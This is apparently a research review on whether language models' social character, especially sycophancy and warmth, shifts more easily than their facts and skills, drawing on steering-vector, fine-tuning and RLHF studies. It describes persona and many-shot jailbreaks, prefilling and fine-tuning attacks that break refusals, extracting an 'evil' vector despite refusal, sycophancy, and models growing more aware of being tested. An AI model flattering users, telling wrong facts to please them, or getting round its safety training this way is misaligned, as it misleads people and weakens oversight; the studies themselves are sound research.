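Steering toward the assistant had the opposite effect. Lu and colleagues tested it against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. These prompts raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.5–4.5% to 65–89%, depending on the model. Steering reduced the rate considerably, mostly because the models engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. A later variant, activation capping, intervenes only when an activation moves too far from the assistant end.

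The rise under the jailbreaks may be more relevant to fragility than the steering, because it required only text. But the jailbreaks were selected to change the character, and the experiment did not measure how much an equally well-designed prompt could change the models' factual answers. The three models are also well behind the strongest current ones, and none of them reasoned in writing before answering.

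### Role vectors against sycophancy

Lu and colleagues published their role vectors, so others could test how closely a vector has to match a trait to change it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used three vectors for critical roles (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) and three for conformist ones (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). None came from data about sycophancy. For comparison, they built a vector for sycophancy from about 2,000 questions, each with one sycophantic and one honest answer.

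They tested Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B on 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches it. Each question appeared with the answers in both orders, because Gemma chose option A 93% of the time. The main measure was

log P(answer that matches the user's opinion) − log P(other answer),

and the researchers recorded how far steering lowered it. They chose the strength of each vector on one half of the questions and tested it on the other, although some overlap remained between repeated splits.

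Vectors for all three critical roles reduced sycophancy in both models, averaging 68% of the targeted vector's reduction in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The answers themselves changed more modestly. Without steering, Gemma chose the sycophantic answer 59.7% of the time. The Skeptic vector lowered this by 9.6 percentage points, and the targeted vector lowered it by 8.9.

A role's name is a poor guide to how steering with its vector will affect sycophancy. Steering toward the conformist roles did not reliably increase it. In Gemma, the average increase was only 0.03, and the results varied between splits. Qwen already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, which left little room for an increase, and steering it strongly toward Pacifist made it repeat one phrase over and over. The critical roles Scientist and Contrarian reduced sycophancy in both models, but only when Gemma was steered toward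 them and Qwen away from them.

The role vectors were also nearly at right angles to the targeted one, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Two very different pushes can have the same effect if the behaviour depends on several coordinates. Suppose a model's preference for agreeing depends on the sum of two coordinates. Lowering either coordinate by 1 reduces the sum by 1, even though the two pushes are at right angles. Speaking of *the* direction for sycophancy would therefore be misleading. In preliminary work on very small models, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, found that a sycophancy vector was most similar to one for extraversion, which is not an obvious opposite of being a judge or a sceptic.

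Kelkar and colleagues also steered with ten random vectors at the same strength as the critical roles. In Gemma, the random vectors lowered the measure by only 0.15 on average, and the critical roles lowered it 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations further. In Qwen, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average and their effects varied widely, so the critical roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond that average. Part of the critical roles' effect in Qwen may come from pushing the activations, regardless of direction.

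This control is more informative about the fragility hypothesis than the main result, because a random push does not target any trait. The control would support the hypothesis if the same pushes left knowledge intact. Kelkar and colleagues checked 16 factual claims in Qwen, and the model gave the correct fact every time under the Skeptic and Judge vectors. But the random vector in that check was ten times as strong as in the sycophancy test, and the model produced only repetitive non-answers under it. There is therefore no comparison of sycophancy and knowledge under an equal random push.

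### Facts, skills and refusals also have directions

Steering changes factual answers as well as social traits, so its effect on social traits isn't by itself evidence that they are easier to disturb. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) told four small models to support or reject a statement and compared their activations just before true and false answers. They then pushed the activations along the difference. In Llama, Mistral and SmolLM models, this flipped the answer between true and false in nearly every case. In Qwen3-4B, the rate ranged from 11% to 100%, depending on the statements and on whether the prompt included background text.

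These figures are for whichever layer and strength flipped the most answers, so they show steering's maximum effect. They also measure only what the models asserted while following an instruction about which answer to give. A flipped answer, like a sycophantic one, does not mean that the weights have lost the fact. Steering can also help restore a correct answer. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a push from "false" toward "true" tended to make the correct completion of a sentence more probable, even after several false sentences.

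Skills are less straightforward. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors that improve mathematical reasoning in two models. These vectors were trained rather than computed by subtracting averages. At the last layer, such a vector worked largely by making answers start with words such as "To" or "Step", and starting the Qwen model's answers that way without the vector recovered much of the gain. Vectors in the middle layers often brought strong improvements that are harder to explain. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found directions that make a model backtrack more often or express more uncertainty, but these are habits of reasoning more than abilities.

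Steering with ready-made directions does not reliably improve performance. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several steering methods on following instructions, reasoning and using software tools. With one method, Qwen3-8B was slightly better than with a prompt at choosing between using a tool, asking for missing information and declining (42.0% against 40.5%), but worse on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%). Gains in reasoning did not consistently carry over to new kinds of problems, and steering could substantially damage performance on the task.

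So a skill may be easy to damage with one vector but hard to improve. Researchers count a push in either direction as successful steering for a disposition, but for a skill they count only an improvement and record a loss as a side effect. In a comparison of fragility, however, a fall in reasoning ability counts as a shift just as a rise in flattery does.

Directions can also affect refusals, which developers train deliberately. Lu and colleagues cite work in which removing a single direction from the activations changed whether models refused requests. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not extract an "evil" vector directly from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it refused to write the evil examples they needed to average. They took the vector from a fine-tuned version that did comply and added it to the original model. At the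 best layer, the average evil score reached 62 out of 100, though answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44. When the model still refused, it usually did so partway through its written reasoning.

### Do social traits respond more strongly?

Since many kinds of behaviour have a direction, the useful comparison is one of degree. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with a role prompt for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored how well the answers showed the intended behaviour, from 0 to 100:

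| Behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, including sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change dispositions but has trouble supplying knowledge, such as the details of Curie's life. This fits the hypothesis only partly. They did not test whether a vector that cannot add biographical knowledge might still remove it, and steering produced the pirate persona much less well than a prompt did. In most cases the trait score rose with steering strength (α), peaked at a low or moderate α and then fell. In that analysis personality traits peaked lower than character types, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

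Steering also weakened the model's other abilities. Its coherence score averaged 49, compared with about 88 under prompts, and its relevance to the question averaged 44, compared with about 80. These averages cover all trials, and both scores dropped steadily as α increased, so weaker steering would score higher. Even so, the experiment does not show that character can change while competence stays the same.

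Zeng and colleagues extracted vectors for 53 traits from Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points under the strongest steering, and steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy were among the traits that moved most. Traits related to competent work, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, gained only 3.8 points on average in Qwen and 2.4 in gpt-oss.

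A ceiling effect explains at least part of this apparent support for the hypothesis, because a trait that starts at 95 cannot rise by more than 5 points, however easily it moves. Zeng and colleagues added vectors but did not systematically subtract them, so they did not find out whether subtraction would make a resourceful model helpless. Several social traits, including patience, gentleness and empathy, were also natural in both models. And hallucination, a failure of factual reliability, was about as easy to bring out as sycophancy. The results divide more clearly between what these models do by default and what they don't than between character and knowledge.

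There is also a mathematical reason why finding a direction proves little. Let s(h) be any score that varies smoothly with the activation h, such as the log-odds of agreeing with the user or of naming Paris as the capital of France. For a small push of size α in the direction u, where u has length 1,

s(h + αu) − s(h) ≈ α (g · u),

where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which s changes with each coordinate of h. Unless g is zero, pushing along g raises the score and pushing against it lowers the score. On any given prompt, then, almost every behaviour has a direction that moves it. It is more remarkable that one persona vector works across many prompts, because this means that the model represents the trait in a consistent way. A trait can have a consistent representation and still take a large push to change.

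Fragility depends on how far a push of a given size moves the score, and the coefficients in these studies can't be compared directly. Kelkar and colleagues used pushes of length 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen, because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layer they chose. Adarsh and colleagues used lengths of 5 to 50 in other models, while Zeng and colleagues used multiples of each vector's own length. The gap between the two groups of activations can't be used instead, because its correlation with the success of steering was −0.05 across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours. A fair test would push the same layer of one model by the same fraction of its usual activation length, in both directions, and measure sycophancy and knowledge together, which none of these studies did.

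A trait could be very easy to change for someone who has its vector, yet stable in ordinary use if ordinary disturbances rarely point in that direction. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, a small push in a random direction typically changes a score only about 1/√5,000, or one seventieth, as much as a push of the same size in the most effective direction. Training data, however, sometimes push the model along a trait's vector. Lambert describes a screening method that compares the activations for a training example with the model's own along a persona vector. It flags examples with a large difference as likely to shift the trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

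## Why post-training may hold a character only loosely

Lu and colleagues conclude from their work on the Assistant Axis that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character. Researchers have offered four explanations. Pretraining may leave the model able to play many other characters, post-training may use too little text to fix one of them, post-training may act mainly on the opening words of an answer, or the assistant character may never have been fully defined. More than one of these can be true, but they don't all imply that social traits are more fragile than facts and skills.

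### One character among many

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues treats the stock of characters that a model acquires in pretraining as a probability distribution, and post-training as evidence about which of them is the Assistant. An answer that a helpful character would give makes helpful characters more probable and rude or manipulative ones less so. In symbols,

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c),

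where c is a character, x a prompt, y the answer in the training data, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

As an invented example, suppose a candid assistant and a flattering one start out equally probable, and each training example is three times as likely to come from the candid one. Five examples raise the odds to 3⁵, or 243 to 1, in favour of the candid assistant. If five remarks in a later conversation each favour the flatterer by three to one, the odds return to even. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks this way. A prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies. But they do not take the formula literally, and the view that fine-tuning only updates such probabilities seems too strong to them.

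Some of the evidence Marks and colleagues cite comes from experiments on features, which are patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activations. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active when people in pretraining text show those traits, and strengthening these features makes the Assistant show those traits too. Marks and colleagues caution that the features a model keeps from pretraining may also be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate how often models reuse features.

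Lu and colleagues tested whether the Assistant Axis has a meaning before post-training. They computed it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base models, which have only been pretrained. Because base models don't follow instructions, the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each at every steering strength. With steering toward the assistant end, the continuations described therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The self-descriptions more often included words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Gemma's self-descriptions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's became less open to experience.

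These models had therefore learned to associate professional help with agreeableness before anyone trained them as assistants, and post-training added other associations, such as being an AI. This suggests that agreeableness is probably not something a model learns only in post-training.

Other characters also remain available after post-training. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of seven small models. They described a person in the prompt, changed one attribute, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted the log-odds of choosing one answer over another. The effects were already present in the base models and generally kept their direction. Post-training multiplied their average size by between 0.76 and 4.96. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in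 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, although the effect of gender shrank. Some of the increase may come from a general sharpening of the model's probabilities, but sharpening would enlarge every log-odds difference, so it can't alone explain why some effects shrank.

However, a character can be stable even if others remain available in the model. If post-training made the odds against another character a million to one, that character would still be in the distribution, but it would take a great deal of evidence to bring it back. Marks and colleagues report a result that suggests post-training can have quite deep effects. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a probability puzzle (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.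 Across 50 versions of this test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability, so post-training had changed the model's predictions even for text that the Assistant does not write.

Selecting a different character can also change what a model states as fact, because characters have beliefs. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. It may still be able to give the right number when playing another character.

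### The amount of text

The second explanation is about quantity. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to what they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them. Their argument treats a model as a program for compressing text. A good predictor can store a text in fewer bits, because it gives short codes to likely tokens. Let D₁ be a large dataset such as the pretraining text, D₂ a smaller one used for alignment, and D₃ a still smaller one that disturbs the model. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, their theorem states that

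dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl),

where l = |D₃|/|D₂| is much less than 1 and k = |D₁|/|D₂| is much greater than 1. The symbol Θ means that the two sides are proportional up to a constant factor. If pretraining used 10 trillion tokens and alignment 10 billion, k would be 1,000, and a small disturbance would damage the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

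Ji and colleagues compare a model trained on two datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, and the stiffer one stretches less. Stiffness corresponds to a dataset's size, and stretch corresponds to the change in how far the model's probabilities are from that dataset's.

The theorem assumes that an ideal compressor handles all three datasets together and that the probabilities of the answers follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution. Real fine-tuning happens after pretraining and usually does not repeat the pretraining text, so the theorem motivates the claim more than it proves it.

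Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training toward an earlier version gave a lower training loss than training toward a later one in all 27 comparisons, which covered three Llama models and three datasets. The margin was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). A later version has already passed through the earlier state, which could make returning to it easier even without any pull from pretraining.

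Their other experiment tests something closer to a social trait, because half of it concerns tone. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more of the first training initially lost the trained behaviour faster, and then the decline levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

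Later work supports the rebound but not entirely the reason for it. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive how the probability p of a trained behaviour changes during supervised fine-tuning. In the simplest case, at a single point in the answer,

change in p ∝ p(1 − p)(R + D), with R = −pC₊ + (1 − p)C₋.

D is the pull of the new data and R is the rebound. C₊ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, given that the answer will show the behaviour, and C₋ is the same sum for answers that won't. Each sum is close to 1 when nearly all such answers continue in the same way, and close to 0 when they vary a lot. If p is 0.9 and both sums are 0.5, R is −0.4. If the answers vary more and both sums are 0.1, R is only −0.08. If p is 0.1 and both sums are 0.5, R is +0.4, so the rebound pushes a rare behaviour up as strongly as it pushed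 the common one down. The formula includes neither pretraining nor the moral or social content of the behaviour.

Huang and colleagues could not measure these quantities directly in full models, but their experiments matched the formula's predictions. Models that had learned harmful behaviour lost it within a few steps of benign training, just as safe models lost their safety. Models trained on safe answers in one fixed template lost them faster than models trained on varied styles, even when the later data were general instructions unrelated to safety.

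They also found that a lost behaviour leaves traces. They reversed the training until models were back at about their original score, then repeated the original training. Models that had received more of it the first time relearned the behaviour faster. A pull toward pretraining does not explain this difference, because the models began retraining with matched scores.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the training examples that cause a model to return toward its pretrained behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 harmless examples. When they chose the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights, the success rate of attacks on the model's safety training rose from 2.1% to 18.4%, compared with a rise to 5.8% for examples near the median. The first group also left the model's outputs closer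 to those of the pretrained model. But the size of the change an example called for had a correlation of only 0.18 to 0.41 with how strongly it pointed back toward the pretrained weights, and only in parts of the last layer. Many examples in the first group also required very short answers from a model that usually gave long ones, so some of the apparent return to pretraining may be a change of format.

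### The first few words

A character could also be loose because training changes only the beginning of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the base version of Llama-2-7B 330 harmful requests. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model already continues a refusal once the first words are in place, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than those words.

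The researchers then compared the probabilities that base and aligned models gave to each token in harmful answers. These differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. When the researchers began an aligned model's answer with part of a harmful one, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as that part got longer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the probabilities of the first tokens most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates.

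Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People rarely write training examples that start to give harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces harmful text later in its response, so there is little of it to penalize.

How far into an answer safety training has an effect depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard one between the 20th and 100th tokens. Even with ordinary training, the model's activations may still indicate a problem later in the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The activations at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation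 became clearer further into the answer.

All of these experiments concern harmful requests, not warmth, agreeableness or giving in to a user. The result may not apply to these traits, because the first words of a refusal largely determine the rest, whereas a patient or friendly manner has to continue in every sentence. Huang and colleagues cite work that found the effects of alignment in early tokens and also in stylistic words, which can occur anywhere in a response. To test whether character training reaches past the first few words, one could start a warm model's answer with a few curt sentences and measure how soon the warmth returns.

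The closest evidence on character is about robustness in general. *Open Character Training* (2025) reports that 11 personas trained into three open models were more robust than personas created by prompting or steering. Training can evidently make a character somewhat robust, but this comparison does not show whether a trained character is less robust than a fact or a skill.

### An incompletely written character

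In the essay *the void* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the assistant was an underspecified character from the start. When developers first asked models to continue a dialogue with a helpful AI assistant, the training text contained no examples of one because none existed yet. According to the summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the instructions and the training for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness constrained the character only lightly. Text about real chatbots then entered the training data of later models and filled in some of the missing details.

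Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* compares the model to an actor hired in mid-2022 to play a helpful, honest and harmless AI without being told whether to sound robotic or sarcastic. That description also doesn't specify how the assistant should respond when an angry user challenges it a third time. According to this argument, the model fills such gaps from whatever is in its context, including the user's tone.

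This explanation differs from selection in when it predicts the character will change. If other characters remain available, strong evidence for any of them should shift the model. If the assistant character has gaps, its behaviour should vary most in situations that training covered least, and a developer could steady it by specifying more of the character. An experiment by Tice and colleagues, cited by Marks and colleagues, fits both accounts. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malicious AI made it behave worse.

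The evidence that today's assistants lack a definite character is weaker. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate controversial topics for up to 20 turns. The debates started out alike across models, but different models then moved toward different content and styles. This happened again when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and in a smaller set of repeated runs. If the models had no definite character, we would not expect their conversations to return to the same content and style.

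One of Ko and Geiping's figures is weaker evidence for this separation than it appears. They divide the average squared distance between two models' final answers by one model's own spread, and take values above 1 as a sign of separation. But this distance already includes the spread of both models, so the ratio can't fall below 1 even if their answers occupy the same region. The plotted paths and the repeated runs are better evidence. In debates between different models, Claude Haiku influenced its partners a good deal while changing relatively little itself, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced, so how loosely a model holds its character also varies between models.

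Underspecification may not distinguish models from people. Kind (2025) points out in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people also speak as different characters in different settings. If text about chatbots gradually fills in the assistant's character, later models should have more definite characters. nostalgebraist has the opposite impression in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, though the evidence is informal.

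### Learned late, or social?

The explanations make different predictions for the three kinds of trait:

| Explanation | Character | Facts | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Shifts when the text is evidence for another character | Remain stored, but a new character may assert something else | Remain, but a new character may not use them |
| Amount of text | Loose if taught late; firm if common in pretraining | The same | The same |
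| First few words | Loose where the opening decides the rest | Firm unless the opening commits the model to an error | Firm unless the opening commits the model to a poor method |
| Incomplete character | Loosest where training left gaps | Firm | Firm |

Of these explanations, only selection and underspecification apply specifically to character. The amount of text matters in the same way for a tone of voice and a programming language. Post-training also improves skills, as it did for OLMoE, so a social trait may shift more easily than a fact from pretraining because the model learned the trait later, not because it is social. Separating these two explanations requires testing non-social skills learned in post-training or social traits learned in pretraining.

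Some of the late training in Ji and colleagues' comparison of going back with going forward is mostly not social. Their three datasets contain general instructions, questions about common misconceptions, and safe and unsafe answers. Across nine comparisons per dataset, going back had a lower loss by an average of 0.039 for general instructions, 0.025 for misconceptions and 0.014 for safety. Losses on different datasets are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign here that socially sensitive training is the easiest to undo. The speed with which harmful behaviour disappeared in Huang and colleagues' experiments also suggests that recent training is unstable whatever its content.

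Social traits that come early are harder to test, because a base model has no settled assistant manner to track through later training. The base models' link between helping and kindness survived post-training, as did most of the persona effects that Zhou and colleagues measured. But both results concern a model's ability to represent a character rather than its tendency to act as that character by default.

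Skills raise a similar difficulty, because post-training may either teach a skill or bring out one the model already had. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for both. Small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning, while other models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. If the amount of training is what matters, a skill that post-training only brings out should be hard to shift, while a new skill should shift as easily as a new manner.

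A direct test would teach one model a new manner and a new non-social skill, such as an invented notation for calling software tools, using the same number of equally varied examples for each. Once both reached the same success rate, the experimenter would train the model on neutral data and record which declined faster. If the manner did, its social content would be a plausible reason. If both declined at the same rate, the fact that the model learned them late in training would be enough to explain the result.

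## Fine-tuning and reward training that change social manner

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to have a warmer manner and then checked how often the models got facts wrong. They did not train a comparable skill, so the experiment can't show whether manner shifts more easily than skill, but it does show that factual accuracy can change when a developer tries to change only the tone.

### Training for warmth

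The training data came from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. These contained 3,667 answers to factual questions, requests for advice, creative tasks, technical problems and other prompts. GPT-4o rewrote every answer to sound warmer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the instructions. They told GPT-4o to write in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", add reassurance, validate the user's feelings, use an informal "we" and leave all factual details unchanged.

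The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, all from 2024. The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, a much older model, to compute how much more probable an answer is after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two epochs.

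Both versions answered the same questions in their own words, with 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the answers. One question was whether Hitler died in Berlin in 1945 or escaped to Argentina. The warm Mistral-Small suggested exploring this "intriguing piece of history" together, then wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

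The warm models had higher error rates on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusts for differences between models and tasks. The original models got only 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task, so the relative increase was large, averaging 60%.

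The gap in error rate between the warm models and the originals also depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness, and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

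The abstract gives a higher range, of 10 to 30 points. It probably describes the larger gaps for particular models and kinds of message, because the averages are mostly below it. In the earlier version, Ibrahim and colleagues list results for 18 kinds of message in each model, and the gap reaches 10 points in about a third of these cases. The table shows how many percentage points more errors each warm model made than its original:

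| Model | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Sadness widened the gap in Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, so the average of 11.9 points combines effects in opposite directions.

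The warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher than the original models' even when users stated no belief, so most of the 11-point gap under false beliefs is not sycophancy in the strict sense. When a false belief was the only addition to a question, the average gap widened only from 6.8 to 8.6 points, and in Llama-70B and Mistral-Small it did not widen at all. Warmth training made the models less accurate in general and, less consistently, more deferential.

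### Flat capability tests and less accurate answers

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, except Llama-8B, which scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This supports the claim that a model's character can change while its scores on standard capability tests stay about the same. For four of the five models, a developer looking only at these tests would have seen no sign of a problem.

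The same results also suggest that character and accuracy are not cleanly separate. If training had erased many facts, MMLU scores should have fallen, so the warm models probably still had most of the facts but stated them less reliably in conversation. However, MMLU answers are single letters, which leave little room for manner, while the four factual tasks required free text, sampled at a higher temperature. Asking the models the same questions in both formats would show how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the manner of answering.

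To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across message types, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

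On plain questions, Llama-70B was right about 78% of the time before any of this training, 74% after warm training and 85% after cold training. Changing a model's manner therefore seems able to lower or raise its accuracy. However, the cold answers may have differed from the warm ones in other ways, such as being more direct, which could itself improve accuracy. The warm models also wrote shorter answers than the originals, but this explains little of their rise in errors, since adjusting for length only reduced the average rise from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

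How much a warm manner reduces accuracy, if at all, depends on the model and on how the developer produces the warmth. When the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training on them, Qwen-32B's error rate rose 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's error rate fell 4.4 points on plain questions.

### Agreeable characters and sycophantic answers

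If agreeableness and sycophancy go together, a developer who trains for one will tend to get the other. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, looked for this link in 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had each model rate every persona on a 40-item agreeableness questionnaire. As each persona, the model then answered 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. A keyword-matching program scored each answer 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement.

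In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more. The correlation was strongest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. It was negative in GPT-OSS 20B, at −0.48, and Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything regardless of its persona. The abstract reports an effect size of up to 2.33 standard deviations between the more and less agreeable halves of the personas, but the largest in the detailed results is 1.28.

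However, in all nine of those models, the average persona agreed with users less than the default assistant did. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement score fell from 0.36 as the default assistant to an average of 0.05 in character. The drop is about four times the standard deviation between its personas, so having a persona mattered more than how agreeable that persona was. A character with its own opinions may have reasons to disagree that a default assistant lacks. A short description therefore changed a social trait substantially, but it made the models less agreeable, while people usually worry about them becoming more so.

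The correlation also seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that telling models to be agreeable hardly changed how often they abandoned an answer they had already given. Shah and colleagues, however, measured agreement with an opinion presented for the first time. An agreeable persona could increase that agreement without making the model easier to talk out of an answer.

### Training on sycophancy itself

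In the warmth experiment, training on tone also affected accuracy. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models directly on sycophancy. They fine-tuned two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models, with 20 to 235 billion parameters, on sycophantic answers to questions from a public dataset. They then tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests, lie about facts, express bad values in open-ended answers or repeat common misconceptions.

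Each of these measures rose by less than 5 percentage points. The models did not lose substantially more capability than models trained on the comparison datasets, which included secure and insecure computer code. The sycophancy training did make the models more sensitive to signs of testing. They became better at telling text in the style of an AI researcher from text by an ordinary user, and the improvement was statistically significant in three of the four models.

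Sycophancy training can therefore leave most other behaviour nearly unchanged. This would be stronger evidence that the two are separable if the models became much more sycophantic, but these tests did not measure that change. In the warmth experiment, by contrast, training on tone raised errors on TruthfulQA by 8.4 points. Differences in the models and question formats may fully explain the contrast. Sycophantic examples may also mostly teach a response to a user's stated opinion, whereas the warm examples changed the tone of every answer.

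### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Sycophancy can also increase without any sycophantic training examples, through the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of preference training, in which the probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)).

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, r is the reward model's score, and β is the weight on that score relative to the penalty for differing from π₀.

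As an invented example, suppose a user states a false claim, and the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. By the reward model's formula, the agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement, which start at 0.25, by (0.55/0.45)^β:

| β | Share of answers that agree |
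|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

The rows differ only in the amount of optimization, since the annotators' preference is the same in each. The effect also doesn't require training. Sampling many answers from the original model and returning the one with the highest reward favours agreement in a similar way.

The formula applies to any trait, so a 55% preference for bullet points would grow just as fast. The size of the shift depends on how undecided the model was at the start. With only two kinds of answer, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the starting rate of agreement. The same factor appears in the formula that Huang and colleagues derived for fine-tuning. A model that agreed with the false claim only 0.1% of the time would reach 0.7% at β = 10. Firm knowledge therefore gives some protection against a biased reward, and agreement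 with a user's false belief grows most where the model was already unsure.

In practice, agreeing answers get different rewards, so a developer who checks only the average can wrongly predict whether training will make agreement more common. Suppose corrections always score 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. With weak optimization (β = 0.1), agreement becomes rarer, as its lower average suggests. With stronger optimization (β = 1), it becomes more common, because training greatly raises the probability of the few agreeing answers that score 5.

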